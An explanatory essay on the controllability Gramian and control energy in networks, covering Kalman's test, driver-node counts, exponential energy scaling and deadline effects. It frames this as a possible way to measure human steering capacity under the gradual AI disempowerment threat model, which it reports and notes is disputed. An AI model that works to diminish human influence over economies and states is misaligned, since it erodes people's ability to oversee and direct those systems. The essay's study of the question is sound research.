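# Control energy and the controllability Gramian as graded measures of steering capacity

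## What the controllability Gramian measures

The controllability Gramian is a matrix used in control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how outside inputs can guide a system that changes over time. From it, one can compute the least input that will move a system from one condition to another. Researchers have computed the Gramian for power grids, brains and social networks. It may also help with the harder question of how much capacity people have to steer a system when machines act on it too.

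The question comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over more of that labour and thought, both kinds of influence could shrink without a sudden takeover. The paper calls for research "to estimate the degree of disempowerment", among other work. The forecast is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and traces them to a shared assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. Whether or not the forecast is right, estimating a degree requires a scale, and the obvious statistics don't supply one. Labour's share of US output, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60%, measures how much people contribute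 to the economy. It doesn't measure how far they could move the economy if they tried, which is the kind of thing the Gramian is for.

### The linear model and Kalman's test

Describe a system at one moment by a list of n numbers, the state x. Outsiders act on it through a second list of numbers, the input u. The simplest model that connects the two is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t).

The matrix A describes how each part of the system influences every other part from one step to the next, and B describes where inputs enter and how strongly. In continuous time, the model becomes dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and everything below has a counterpart there. We can picture A as a network in which each number in the state belongs to a node and each nonzero entry of A is a link along which one node affects another.

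A system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Rudolf Kalman gave the standard test in the 1960s, and one can see why it works by following the model for a few steps from rest, x(0) = 0. After one step the state is B u(0). After two it is AB u(0) + B u(1), and after three A^2 B u(0) + AB u(1) + B u(2). So the only states anyone can reach are combinations of the columns of

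C = [B, AB, A^2 B, ..., A^(n-1) B].

If those columns point in n independent directions, meaning C has rank n, the system can reach every state. Otherwise, it stays inside a smaller subspace whatever the input, and allowing more time doesn't help because higher powers of A add no new directions. However, *Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018) notes that in discrete time, a controllable system can fail the test if the interval is too short.

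Control fails, for example, in a star-shaped network where one hub feeds two other nodes and the input reaches only the hub. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) shows that the two outer nodes always move in a fixed proportion because both receive the same signal from the hub, so no input can raise one and lower the other.

### How many nodes must someone drive?

Kalman's test requires the strength of every link, which is unknown for most real networks. In 1974, C.-T. Lin introduced structural controllability, which can be checked from a map of which links exist. A network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of strengths for those links passes Kalman's test. Lin proved that almost every choice then passes, and a tiny change in one link would remove any exception. *The Controllability of Caenorhabditis elegans Neural Network from Larva to Adult*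 (2025), a study of a roundworm's nervous system, uses the structural version because precise connection weights are rarely available.

In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási used the idea in *Controllability of complex networks* to count driver nodes, the nodes that must receive their own independent signals to control the whole network. Their method is to pick as many links as possible such that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Any node that no chosen link points to needs its own signal. If every node has a chosen link pointing to it, one signal is still necessary. A chain of nodes needs one driver, and a star with N nodes needs N − 1.

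They applied this to 37 real networks. The gene regulatory networks needed independent signals at roughly 80% of their nodes, while several social networks needed very few, and one network of 77 nodes inside a manufacturing organisation needed only a single driver node. Sparse networks with very unequal numbers of links per node were the hardest to control. To their surprise, the drivers also tended to avoid the best-connected nodes. They concluded that in some social networks a few individuals could in principle control the whole system. A quick reader could mistake this for a measurement of a social system's steering capacity.

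Müller and Schuppert (2011) challenged the gene result within months. In *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, they pointed out that laboratories were already turning one type of cell into another with five or fewer genes out of about 30,000. Liu and colleagues answered, in a reply published alongside, that moving a cell between a few stable types is a much smaller job than driving it to any state. That seems right, and the distinction matters for human influence too, since hardly anyone wants the power to put an economy into every conceivable state. Liu and colleagues also conceded that the 80% figure depended on very incomplete maps. With ten times as many links, their formula would reduce it to about 11%.

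A second, deeper objection concerns the 2011 model's assumption that a node left alone keeps its value forever unless the data include a link from the node to itself (a self-loop). Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, replied that real nodes rarely behave like that. Molecules degrade, and neurons return to a resting level. The model represents each such tendency as a self-loop, so every node has a link pointing to it, and one signal is enough to control any network. To see why, suppose the links between nodes are removed, each node has a different rate of decay, and all of them receive the same signal. The nodes then respond differently, so this version passes Kalman's test, and by Lin's theorem almost every version with the links restored passes too.

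Nepusz and Vicsek (2011), in *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks*, distinguish driver nodes from driven nodes because, under the matching method, a single signal may have to go to all n nodes. But Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, observe that if a network has self-loops and is strongly connected, meaning that a path of links leads from every node to every other, it is controllable from any single node for almost all link strengths.

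Liu and Barabási give a partial answer, which is that if every self-loop has exactly the same strength, the number of drivers is the same as with no self-loops. The count therefore depends on whether decay rates are identical or merely similar, and a theory that distinguishes only between zero and nonzero link strengths cannot represent similarity. Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics of the 2011 paper and conclude that, because controllability is so common, it is more useful to know whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable, in which case the inputs may have to be impractically large. Baggio, Pasqualetti and Zampieri (2023), in *Energy-Aware Controllability of Complex Networks*, likewise call control from any single node unrealistic in practice and consider energy instead.

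### From a yes or no to a cost

Control energy is the sum of the squared inputs over the steering period. The word "energy" comes from electrical circuits, where the square of a voltage can be proportional to the energy lost. In biological and social systems it just means effort, as noted by Liu and Barabási and in *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015).

Suppose a system starts at rest and reaches a state x in T steps. If U is the vector of all its inputs, latest first, the calculation that led to Kalman's test simplifies to x = CU, where C now has one block for each of the T steps. The control energy is the squared length of U. Usually many choices of U reach the same x, and the shortest one gives the least energy.

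Let W = C C^T, where T denotes the transpose (rows and columns swapped). A candidate list is U* = C^T W^-1 x.

1. It works. Multiplying by C gives C C^T W^-1 x, which is W W^-1 x, which is x.
2. Any other list that works has the form U* + V, where V is a pattern of inputs that cancels itself out by the deadline: CV = 0.
3. U* and V are at right angles, because their inner product is x^T W^-1 C V, and CV is zero. By Pythagoras, the squared length of U* + V is the squared length of U* plus that of V. Adding V only adds cost.
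4. So U* is the cheapest list, and its squared length is x^T W^-1 C C^T W^-1 x, which simplifies to **x^T W^-1 x**.

The matrix W is the controllability Gramian. Multiplying out C C^T turns it into the usual definition,

W = sum of A^k B B^T (A^T)^k, for k from 0 to T − 1.

Each term describes the effect of an input on the state k steps after it enters. In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum. If the system doesn't start from rest, x is the difference between the target state and the state the system would have reached without input, so the controller needs energy only to make up that difference.

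The Gramian W still gives Kalman's answer, because W has an inverse exactly when C has rank n. It also shows how far a given amount of energy can move the system in each direction. The states reachable from rest with at most one unit of energy satisfy x^T W^-1 x ≤ 1 and fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors of W, the directions that W stretches without turning. Moving a distance d along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes d²/λ units of energy, so one unit moves the system a distance of √λ, which is the length of that half-axis. The system moves easily along a long axis, and no input can push it along an axis of length zero. Reducing W to a single number requires choosing a summary, as *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) points out, and different summaries can favour different designs.

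### A chain of two nodes

The smallest useful example is the two-node version of a chain in Pasqualetti and colleagues. The input goes to node 1. At each step node 1 passes half its value to node 2, and neither node keeps anything. Then B is the column (1, 0), AB is the column (0, 1/2), and

W = diag(1, 1/4),

a matrix with 1 and 1/4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse is diag(1, 4). Moving node 1 by one unit costs 1, and moving node 2 by one unit costs 4.

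It is easy to check by hand. For node 1, wait a step and then put in 1. For node 2, put in 2 at the first step, let half of it arrive, and put in nothing more: the energy is 2² = 4. Having both nodes at one takes inputs of 2 and then 1, for a total of 5. The reachable ellipsoid is an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 1/2. (With more nodes the cost of the far end grows exponentially.)

If we weaken the link so that node 1 passes on a hundredth of its value, the system still passes Kalman's test, but the energy needed to move node 2 by one unit rises from 4 to 10,000.

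Control energy also changes the dispute over self-loops. Suppose that two nodes receive the same signal, and that one keeps 50% of its value from step to step while the other keeps 49%. By Kalman's test, some input can raise the first by one and lower the second by one. Doing it in two steps takes an input of 200 followed by one of −99, an energy of 49,801. With 50% and 40%, the energy is only 481. With 50% and 50%, the task is impossible. The structural theory draws a sharp line between identical and similar nodes, whereas the energy rises steadily as the nodes become more alike, which is surely closer to what a person controlling them would experience.

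The chain also gives a first, very crude answer to the question about people and machines. Suppose a person drives node 1 and a machine drives node 2. The person's Gramian, W_H, is diag(1, 1/4) as before, and the machine's, W_A, is diag(0, 1). The person can reach every state but needs 4 units of energy to move node 2 by one unit. The machine needs only 1 unit of energy for the same move but cannot move node 1. Separate inputs contribute separate terms to the sum, so the Gramian of the pair working together is W_H + W_A = diag(1, 5/4). W_H and W_A are each calculated as if the other party applied no input.

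### What the formula assumes

In a linear model, moving twice as far takes four times as much energy, and pushing a value up takes as much energy as pushing it down. Few real systems behave this way everywhere, but many approximately do near a resting point. Liu and Barabási give the example of balancing a stick on the palm, where the linear equations hold while the stick is nearly upright.

Using the formula also requires knowing A and B. This means having a map of the links, the rules by which the parts interact, and the numerical values in those rules. Liu and Barabási judge that having all of these at once is still infeasible for most complex systems. An economy is very unlikely to be an exception.

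Squaring the input is also not always appropriate. A rocket's fuel use is proportional to the size of its thrust, so adding up the plain magnitudes would measure it more accurately. For votes or money, it is not clear what squaring would mean. Units matter too. If the machine's input is measured in units ten times as large, W_A grows a hundredfold although the system is the same. Comparing W_H with W_A therefore requires a decision about how much human input counts as equal to how much machine input, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

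The formula also does not limit the size of any single input. In the two-node chain, moving node 2 by one unit takes an input of 2. An actuator limited to an input of 1 can never move node 2 more than half a unit, however much energy is available over time.

x^T W^-1 x is the minimum energy needed to reach state x at a single moment. Cowan and colleagues stress that the system will then move away unless x is an equilibrium. In the chain, node 2 reaches one and returns to zero a step later. Keeping it at one takes an input of 2 at every step, which also keeps node 1 at two, so no input can hold the state with node 1 at zero and node 2 at one, which took an energy of 4 to reach.

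## A chain steered from one end and the exponential growth of control energy

In the two-node chain, moving the far node by one unit takes four times as much energy as moving the near one. Pasqualetti and colleagues use a longer chain to show how a system can pass Kalman's test and still be practically impossible to control. Their chain has n nodes in a row. At every step, each node passes half its value to the next and keeps nothing, and the only input goes to node 1.

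Whatever enters at node 1 reaches node n after n − 1 steps, halved n − 1 times. To leave one unit there, a controller has to put in 2^(n−1), and the energy is the square of that, 4^(n−1). The Gramian is

W = diag(1, 1/4, 1/16, ..., 1/4^(n−1)),

so the last node is the hardest target of unit length and 4^(n−1) is the worst-case energy of the whole chain. For 10 nodes it is 262,144, and for 20 nodes it is about 2.7 × 10^11. More time doesn't help, because anything that enters more than n − 1 steps before the deadline has already run off the end. A limit on the size of each input is just as bad. If the actuator can't exceed 1, node 10 never moves by more than 1/512.

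A second driver at node 6 of the 10-node chain acts like the head of a new five-node chain, so the energy needed to steer node 10 falls to slightly less than 4^4 = 256. The hardest node to steer is now node 5, which needs exactly 256, and the worst-case energy is 1,024 times smaller than with one driver.

Suppose that a person drives node 1 and a machine drives node 6. The worst-case energy for the two together is 256, about a thousandth of the 262,144 for the person alone. Adding the machine doesn't change the person's own Gramian, W_H, so the person benefits from this reduction only if they can count on the machine's cooperation. The machine alone cannot move the first five nodes.

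### A floor under the energy

A chain with one-way links is a rather special network. Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove a bound for networks that are symmetric, meaning that every link is equally strong in both directions, and stable, meaning that the network returns to rest if left alone. In discrete time, stability requires every eigenvalue of A to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. Let r be the largest of these absolute values and m the number of drivers. Then, however long the time horizon,

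smallest eigenvalue of W ≤ r^(2(⌈n/m⌉ − 1)) / (1 − r²),

where ⌈n/m⌉ is n/m rounded up. The worst-case energy is one over the smallest eigenvalue, so an upper limit on the eigenvalue is a lower limit on the energy. A short argument gives the bound.

1. In a single step, m drivers can push the state in at most m independent directions. Over the last k steps before the deadline, they can push it in at most km.
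2. As long as km is less than n, there is a direction in which these late inputs have no effect. Only earlier inputs can move the system that way, and the network has acted on those at least k times.
3. Each step shrinks any state to at most r times its length, so the earlier inputs arrive with at most r^k of their original strength.
4. The Gramian adds up squared strengths. In this direction the total is at most r^(2k) + r^(2k+2) + ..., which equals r^(2k)/(1 − r²). The largest k for which km is less than n is ⌈n/m⌉ − 1.

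For 100 nodes and r = 0.9, the bound works out as follows.

| Drivers | Nodes per driver | Worst-case energy is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.2 × 10^8 |
| 2 | 50 | 5,800 |
| 4 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.3 |

These are lower bounds, and the true energy can be much higher. The argument depends only on the number of drivers, not their positions, so ten drivers bunched in one corner of the network would do far worse than 1.3.

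The bound depends on the size of the network only through the number of nodes per driver, so the number of drivers must grow in proportion to the number of nodes if the energy is to stay bounded. If r is 0.9 and the worst-case energy must not exceed 100 units, there has to be at least one driver for every 30 nodes, or 4 drivers for 100 nodes and more than 33,000 for a million. Under the structural theory, by contrast, a single driver is often enough whatever the network's size. For the comparison between people and machines, the bound implies that in networks of this kind a fixed number of human inputs loses steering capacity as the system grows.

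The number of drivers must grow in proportion to the number of nodes to keep the energy from growing, but where the drivers are placed also matters. Pasqualetti and colleagues studied a ring in which each node's next value is one sixth of the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values. They cut the ring into groups of four neighbouring nodes and drove the two end nodes of each group, which is half of all nodes. The energy then stayed constant however many groups they added. It didn't stay constant when they placed the same number of drivers at random, probably because a longer ring is more likely to contain a long stretch without a driver.

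### How many drivers do random networks need?

In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) tried to steer simulated networks. They generated random networks with about ten links per node and gave the links and self-loops random strengths between −1 and 1, so most of the networks were not stable and the bound did not cover them. All of them pass Kalman's test with a single driver. For each network, they picked drivers, a starting state and a target, calculated the minimum-energy input using the usual 16 digits of precision, and counted a success if the final state came within a millionth of the target.

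With few drivers, the attempts always failed, but the success rate jumped to nearly one when drivers made up around 20% of the nodes. The jump was sharper in larger networks. Choosing the nodes with the most or fewest links as drivers, instead of random ones, made almost no difference. Pasqualetti and colleagues saw a similarly sudden fall in worst-case energy as they added drivers to models of a 118-node power grid, opinions in an 86-node social network, and an epidemic on a 105-node network.

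These simulations fail below 20% because of rounding errors. Calculating the input requires inverting W, and the errors ruin the result when the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, exceeds about 10^10. Sun and Motter argue that extra digits help very little, because the condition number grows exponentially as drivers are removed. But Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016), in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, used 100 to 200 digits so that they could study networks with few drivers. The 20% figure therefore depends on the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic and the accuracy that Sun and Motter required, but the exponential growth of the condition number does not.

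Anyone steering a real system also has limited precision, usually much worse than a computer's. Nobody knows the strength of an economy's links to three digits, let alone 16. A controller with cruder information needs a better-conditioned Gramian, which probably means more drivers than the simulations required.

Sun and Motter also found that the minimum-energy route to a nearby state can be extremely long. Their smallest example has two variables, where the first receives the input and the second rises at a rate equal to the first. If the first variable is positive, the second is rising, and lowering it even slightly requires pushing the first below zero for a while and then bringing it back. This detour doesn't shrink as the target gets closer. The same thing happens in any network with an undriven node, from almost every starting state. In networks of 100 nodes with 15 drivers, the average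 route to a target 0.01 away had a length of about 100,000. Adding drivers shortened the routes.

Even for a small adjustment, the minimum-energy input may therefore take the system far outside the region where the linear model is accurate. The exception is a system that starts exactly at rest, because its trajectory does shrink as the distance to the target shrinks.

### The longest control chain

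Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, suggest that most of the energy needed to control a complex network goes to its longest control chain. A control chain is the shortest path from a driver to a node without an input of its own. The energy needed to control a chain rises exponentially with its length, so the longest one needs orders of magnitude more than the others. In their simulations, the energy for a whole network was similar in magnitude to the energy for its longest control chain alone, particularly when that chain was long.

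This explains why control with the minimum number of drivers, found by the method in the previous section, often fails in practice. Fewer drivers mean longer chains. Chen and colleagues generated directed networks of 100 nodes and varied the share of links that point from less connected to better connected nodes. They counted a network as controllable in practice if the condition number of W stayed under a threshold such as 10^12. The networks that needed the fewest drivers were the least likely to pass, and almost none of them did when nodes averaged six or eight links. Chen and colleagues then tested 18 of the real networks for which Liu and colleagues had counted drivers in 2011, and 15 failed with the minimum number.

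As in the 10-node chain, adding a driver reduces the energy. A single extra driver near the middle of a one-way chain reduced it by nearly seven orders of magnitude. In the model of an electrical circuit, a row of seven resistors and capacitors, the reduction was nearly ten orders of magnitude.

Chen and colleagues report in this preprint that three journals had rejected it, so some caution about the details is reasonable. The central idea has better support. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (Klickstein and Sorrentino, 2018) derives the exact energy for one driver node and one target node on an infinitely long path with two-way links. The energy grows exponentially with the distance between the two nodes, and grows faster if each node returns to rest more quickly.

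They then compared this formula with every driver and target pair in several finite networks. In random networks of 300 nodes, including ones with very unequal numbers of links per node, the formula came close to the highest energy at each distance. Most pairs needed about a tenth of that energy, because a real network often has several shortest paths between two nodes, and signals that arrive by parallel routes add up. On the Northern European power grid, the formula sometimes overestimated the highest energy at a given distance and very rarely underestimated it. The grid has dead ends, which are chains attached to a denser core, and the formula is least accurate for a node at the end of a finite chain. Where all nodes had exactly three links, it greatly overestimated the energy at long distances.

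So distance from the nearest input is a decent first guess at how hard a node is to move, which can be corrected for the number of alternative routes.

### Steering only part of the network

Worst-case energy also accounts for target states that nobody would want to reach. Klickstein and colleagues studied the case where only some nodes must reach target values and the others may end up anywhere.

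The two nearly identical nodes from the previous section keep 50% and 49% of their values. Moving them in opposite directions took 49,801 units of energy, but raising the first by one in the same two steps and leaving the second free takes 0.8. In general, the minimum energy for moving node i alone by one unit is 1/W_ii, where W_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of W. Lindmark and Altafini (2018) prove this in *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems*. For several targets, the calculation keeps only the rows and columns of W that belong to those targets, then inverts the resulting matrix.

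Removing a target never raises the worst-case energy and usually lowers it substantially. In a three-node example from Klickstein and colleagues, one manoeuvre takes 382 units of energy with all three nodes as targets and 66.3 with only one. For larger networks, they drove about half the nodes, picked targets at random, and reduced the share of targets from 100% to 10%, simulating fifty networks for each setting. The logarithm of the worst-case energy fell roughly linearly with the share of targets, so removing each further tenth of the nodes from the target set divided the energy by about the same factor.

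The factor varied widely and was largest in sparse networks with very unequal numbers of links per node, which also take the most energy to control completely. Making the numbers of links more unequal increased the slope of the line ten to twenty times, while cutting the drivers from half of the nodes to a fifth only doubled it. Real food webs, circuits, metabolic networks and social networks showed the same straight-line pattern. Every real network that was compared with randomly rewired copies had a steeper slope than the copies, so something about its structure beyond the number of links per node increases the energy saved by controlling only part of the network.

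Which of two systems is harder to steer can depend on what fraction of their nodes are targets. For example, an electronic circuit was harder to control than a metabolic network when every node was a target, but when fewer than about 60% of the nodes were targets, the metabolic network was harder on average. A comparison of human with automated inputs could reverse in the same way.

Partial control also has a drawback, because the formula doesn't account for what happens to the other nodes. A government that reached its inflation target using the least control energy might end up with almost any level of unemployment.

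### Networks that escape

Some large systems are practical to steer from a few points. If each node in the chain passes on twice its value instead of half, the Gramian becomes diag(1, 4, 16, ...). Node 1 is now the hardest to move, and moving it by one unit takes an energy of 1. Moving node 10 by one unit takes 1/262,144. The argument for the bound fails at its third step because the network now amplifies the signals passing through it.

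Both chains have the same eigenvalues, all zero, so the eigenvalues of A alone don't determine whether a network takes little energy to control or a prohibitive amount. The amplifying chain is easy to steer from node 1, but any accidental disturbance there grows by the same factor as a deliberate input.

*Control Energy Exponents in Large-Scale Networks* (Baggio, 2023) models the chain in continuous time. Each node decays at a rate δ and acts on the next with strength α. The worst-case energy then grows with the number of nodes n at least as fast as (1 + 2δ/α)^(2n). Each extra node multiplies this bound by 9 when α equals δ, and by 2.25 when α is four times δ. The factor approaches 1 as the links get stronger but never reaches it, so the energy grows exponentially at every link strength.

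The difference arises because pulses blur in continuous time. In the discrete chain, a pulse moves whole from one node to the next, and the controller can time a separate pulse for each node. In continuous time, a pulse spreads out as it travels, so neighbouring nodes receive similar signals. Raising one and lowering the next then takes a lot of energy, for the same reason as with the 50% and 49% nodes. Sun and Motter give the example of a continuous chain with no decay and links of strength one. Its Kalman matrix is the identity, which is as far from failing the rank test as a matrix can be, but its Gramian still becomes exponentially close to singular as the chain gets longer.

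Amplification helps in continuous time if the goal is to control only the last node. With α four times δ and unlimited time, moving that node alone takes less energy with every node added to the chain, while setting all the nodes to chosen values together takes more.

Slow modes also lower the control energy. If a single node keeps a fraction a of its value at each step, moving it by one unit with unlimited time takes energy 1 − a², which is 0.75 if it keeps half and about 0.02 if it keeps 99%. The slower node needs less energy because it retains more of the earlier inputs. Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *Minimum energy control for complex networks*, tested this on random networks of 1,000 nodes whose eigenvalues they could shift. They counted the energy needed both to move the network away from rest and to return it, because an unstable mode takes little energy to excite but much more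 to bring back. The energy fell as the modes grew or decayed more slowly, including when they oscillated, on all three measures they used and for every number of drivers.

If r rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the floor on control energy for one driver and 100 nodes drops from 2 × 10^8 to about 0.15, which is too low to be an obstacle. With 1,000 nodes, the floor rises again to about 10^7. Slow modes delay the exponential growth until the network is larger, and remove it only in the limit where nothing decays.

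One slow mode is not enough either. Suppose each node in the ring takes the plain average of itself and its two neighbours. The overall average then never decays, but about half the modes shrink to at most a third of their previous value at each step. The formula that Pasqualetti and colleagues derive for this case implies that at least about 16% of the nodes must still be drivers to keep the worst-case energy at or below 100 units.

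The direction of influence also affects control energy. In many networks, some nodes mostly send influence and others mostly receive it. Lindmark and Altafini study this through non-normality, a mathematical property of networks with strongly directional links. They measure the energy that flows from one node to another by applying a unit pulse to the first and summing the squares of its effect on the second at each step. Putting inputs at the best net senders lowers both the average and the worst-case control energy. Node 1 of the amplifying chain is an extreme net sender.

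Lindmark and Altafini experimented with 1,000-node networks. In sparse random networks, driving the nodes with the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming weight made the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian more than twice as large as driving random nodes did. In networks where some nodes had many more outgoing than incoming links, the gain reached two orders of magnitude. Choosing drivers by this ratio is a rule of thumb and, as they acknowledge, lacks a complete theoretical justification.

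### When the growth must be exponential

Baggio and Zampieri (2023), in *Controllability of Large-Scale Networks*, give conditions under which the energy has to grow exponentially for a network with one input. Baggio states a version for any fixed number of drivers. Picture a network that gains nodes while the number of drivers stays below some limit. The worst-case energy grows at least exponentially if two things hold:

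- All modes decay, and as the network grows, their eigenvalues stay within a bounded region that doesn't touch the boundary between decay and growth. This excludes networks whose slowest modes become ever slower with size.
- The network is not too directional. In a symmetric network, the eigenvectors of A are at right angles. Here they may lean towards each other, but a standard measure of how nearly they coincide (the condition number of the eigenvector matrix) may grow no faster than some power of n.

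For a single input, they also calculate how fast the energy grows. The control energy exponent is the amount that each extra node adds, in the long run, to the natural logarithm of the worst-case energy. If the eigenvalues of A settle into a density φ as the network grows, and the network doesn't come too close to being uncontrollable, the exponent is

ρ = 2 max over λ of ∫ log |(λ + μ)/(λ − μ)| φ(μ) dμ,

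where λ ranges over the values that the eigenvalues can take. The fraction is large when two eigenvalues are close together compared with their distance from zero. In other words, control is most expensive when many modes decay quickly and at similar rates, which is the problem of the nearly identical nodes on the scale of a whole network.

One of Baggio's examples is a line of nodes with two-way links of strength 1 and a decay rate of 3. The formula gives an exponent of about 4.1, so once the chain is long, each added node multiplies the worst-case energy by about 62. The maximum occurs at the fastest-decaying mode, so that mode is the hardest to steer.

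The one-way chain with weights of 1/2 is too directional to meet these conditions, yet its energy grows exponentially because every step shrinks every state. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Finding the exponents for several inputs and estimating the density φ for real networks are still open problems. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) still lists how much energy a sparse choice of inputs requires among the field's basic design questions.

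The exponential law is therefore well supported for networks in which influence fades, travels about equally well in both directions, and enters at a number of points that grows more slowly than the network. A power grid or a group of friends who listen to one another may come close to meeting these conditions. It is much harder to tell whether the law applies to an economy or a state, because orders and prices travel through it in preferred directions, some signals grow on the way, and some of its modes last for decades. The control energy people need to steer such a system depends both on how many of them still have an input and on whether the links between them and the rest of the system weaken or strengthen that input.

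## Steering against a deadline

In most systems, the control energy depends heavily on the time horizon T, the time allowed for steering. The one-way chain where each node passes on half its value was an exception. Extra time didn't make its far end any easier to move, because early inputs had already left the chain.

### A cart on a track

The state of a unit-mass cart on a frictionless track is its position and velocity, and the input is the force on it. Trélat and Zuazua (2026) use this system as an example in *Two-term small-time spectral expansions for controllability Gramians*. Its Gramian over a time T has T^3/3 (for position) and T (for velocity) on the diagonal and T^2/2 in the other two entries. Inverting it gives an energy of 12/T^3 for moving the cart one unit and stopping it there. Halving the time therefore multiplies the energy by eight, for example from 12 units when T is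 1 to 96 when T is 1/2.

The minimum-energy force falls linearly from 6/T^2 to −6/T^2, passing through zero at half time, so the cart accelerates for the first half and brakes for the second. The energy scales as 1/T^3 because covering one unit in time T takes a speed of about 1/T, and gaining and losing that speed in the same time takes a force of about 1/T^2. Squaring the force gives 1/T^4, and applying it for a time T gives 1/T^3. Most of the factor of 12 in the energy comes from requiring the cart to stop. If it may arrive at any speed, the energy is only 3/T^3.

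The exponent of T depends on how effort is measured. If effort is the total magnitude of the force over time, as with a rocket's fuel, the best strategy is a short, strong push at the start and another at the end, and the total is 2/T. If effort is the peak force, the minimum is 4/T^2. A shorter deadline requires more effort on every measure, but the increase is steepest when the input is squared.

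### Longer chains, steeper deadlines

The cart becomes part of a longer chain if its position sets the growth rate of a third quantity, which sets the growth rate of a fourth, and so on. *Time-iteration methods for controllability* (Marbach, 2026) gives the constants for such a chain. The table shows the energy needed to raise the last quantity by one unit and leave all the others at zero.

| Quantities in the chain | Energy | Halving the time multiplies it by |
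|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/T | 2 |
| 2 (the cart) | 12/T^3 | 8 |
| 3 | 720/T^5 | 32 |
| 4 | 100,800/T^7 | 128 |

Each extra step between the input and the target adds 2 to the exponent. With plenty of time, the longer chains need less energy. At T = 10, the chain of four needs about a hundredth of a unit, while the chain of one needs a tenth. Nothing in these chains decays, so the effect of a small early push keeps accumulating.

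A theorem by Seidman and Yong, which Marbach proves, extends the pattern to every controllable linear system. If A^K B is the last block needed to pass Kalman's test, the worst-case energy grows like 1/T^(2K+1) as T approaches zero. For the cart, K is 1, so the worst-case energy grows like 1/T^3.

With a single input, each block adds only one new direction, so K is n − 1 and the exponent is 2n − 1, however the links are arranged. This holds even if the driver node feeds every other node directly, because those nodes at first respond in fixed proportion, and the controller can separate them only through weaker effects that take longer to appear. Trélat and Zuazua describe how all the eigenvalues of the Gramian shrink, as T, T^3, T^5 and so on up to T^(2n−1). Link strengths and differences between the nodes' decay rates affect the constants in front of these powers. Changing every node's decay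 rate by the same amount adds only a correction that vanishes as T does, so whether a system is stable hardly matters when the deadline is short enough.

With more inputs, the worst-case energy rises less steeply as the deadline T shortens. Trélat and Zuazua (2026), in *Optimal Actuator Design across Ranks and Control Horizons*, fix the total strength of k inputs and choose the best directions for them. For almost any n-state system, the worst-case energy then grows as 1/T^(2⌈n/k⌉−1) as T shrinks. With 20 states, the exponent is 39 for one input, 19 for two, 7 for five and 1 for twenty. The number of states per input, which set the minimum energy in symmetric networks with unlimited time, here determines how fast the energy grows as T shrinks.

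A longer deadline can sometimes make up for missing inputs. Trélat and Zuazua consider a two-component state that rotates at a steady rate, with a single input that always pushes in the same direction. If the deadline comes after the state has rotated a tenth of a radian (about 6 degrees), the worst-case energy is about 600 times that of the best two-input design. After exactly half a turn, the two energies are equal because the rotation has spread the pushes evenly over all directions. In symmetric networks, by contrast, any design with fewer inputs than states has a higher worst-case energy than the best design with as many inputs as states, whatever the deadline.

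### Simulated networks with one driver

In *Controlling complex networks*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012) studied how the energy needed to control a network depends on the time allowed. They generated random networks with two-way links of random strength, drove one node, and calculated the energy needed to return the network to zero from a starting state one unit away. Because this energy depends on the starting state, they studied the states that require the least and the most.

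The networks tested for the easiest direction had 500 nodes, some with a few highly connected hubs and some without. When the time T was short, the energy was about 1/T in all of them, whichever node was driven. This is expected, since the driver node itself is the easiest thing to change quickly. The network tested for the hardest direction had only 20 nodes. Its energy fell with time along a line with a slope of about −36 on logarithmic scales, so halving the time multiplies the energy by roughly 70 billion. Changing the driver node or the decay rates didn't alter the slope.

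The theorem gives an exponent of 39 for 20 nodes and one input. The simulated exponent probably differs because of the range of times in the simulation, since 39 is the limit as T approaches zero. The close agreement is reassuring because Yan and colleagues had no formula for the exponent.

Li and Liu (2020) review this work in *Controlling network dynamics* and note that the upper bound, the hardest case, governs the energy for a random target. Nearly every target has some component in the hardest direction, and the average energy is at least the worst-case energy divided by the number of nodes. In a 20-node network, that factor of 20 is small compared with the 70-billion-fold increase in worst-case energy when the time halves.

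### Reaching a state and returning to rest

Over a long horizon, it matters whether a system is being steered toward zero or away from it. Yan and colleagues studied steering a system back to zero, which a stable system does without control input. Moving it away from zero requires input, and a system with one variable is enough to show the difference.

Let dx/dt = −x + u, so that x decays towards zero without input. For a deadline T, the Gramian is (1 − e^(−2T))/2, so reaching 1 from 0 takes energy 2/(1 − e^(−2T)). Returning from 1 to 0 takes e^(−2T) times as much energy, because the controller has to cancel only the e^(−T) that would remain at the deadline.

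| Time allowed | Energy to reach 1 from 0 | Energy to return from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2.005 | 0.005 |
| No limit | 2 | 0 |

The two energies differ by exactly 2 at every horizon. When time is short, this difference is minor because the variable has hardly begun to decay. At long horizons, it makes up nearly all of the energy needed to reach 1. Reaching 1 always takes at least 2 units of energy, because the effect of early input decays before the deadline. With unlimited time, the input that uses the least energy stays close to zero until near the end and uses half of its energy in the last 0.35 units of time.

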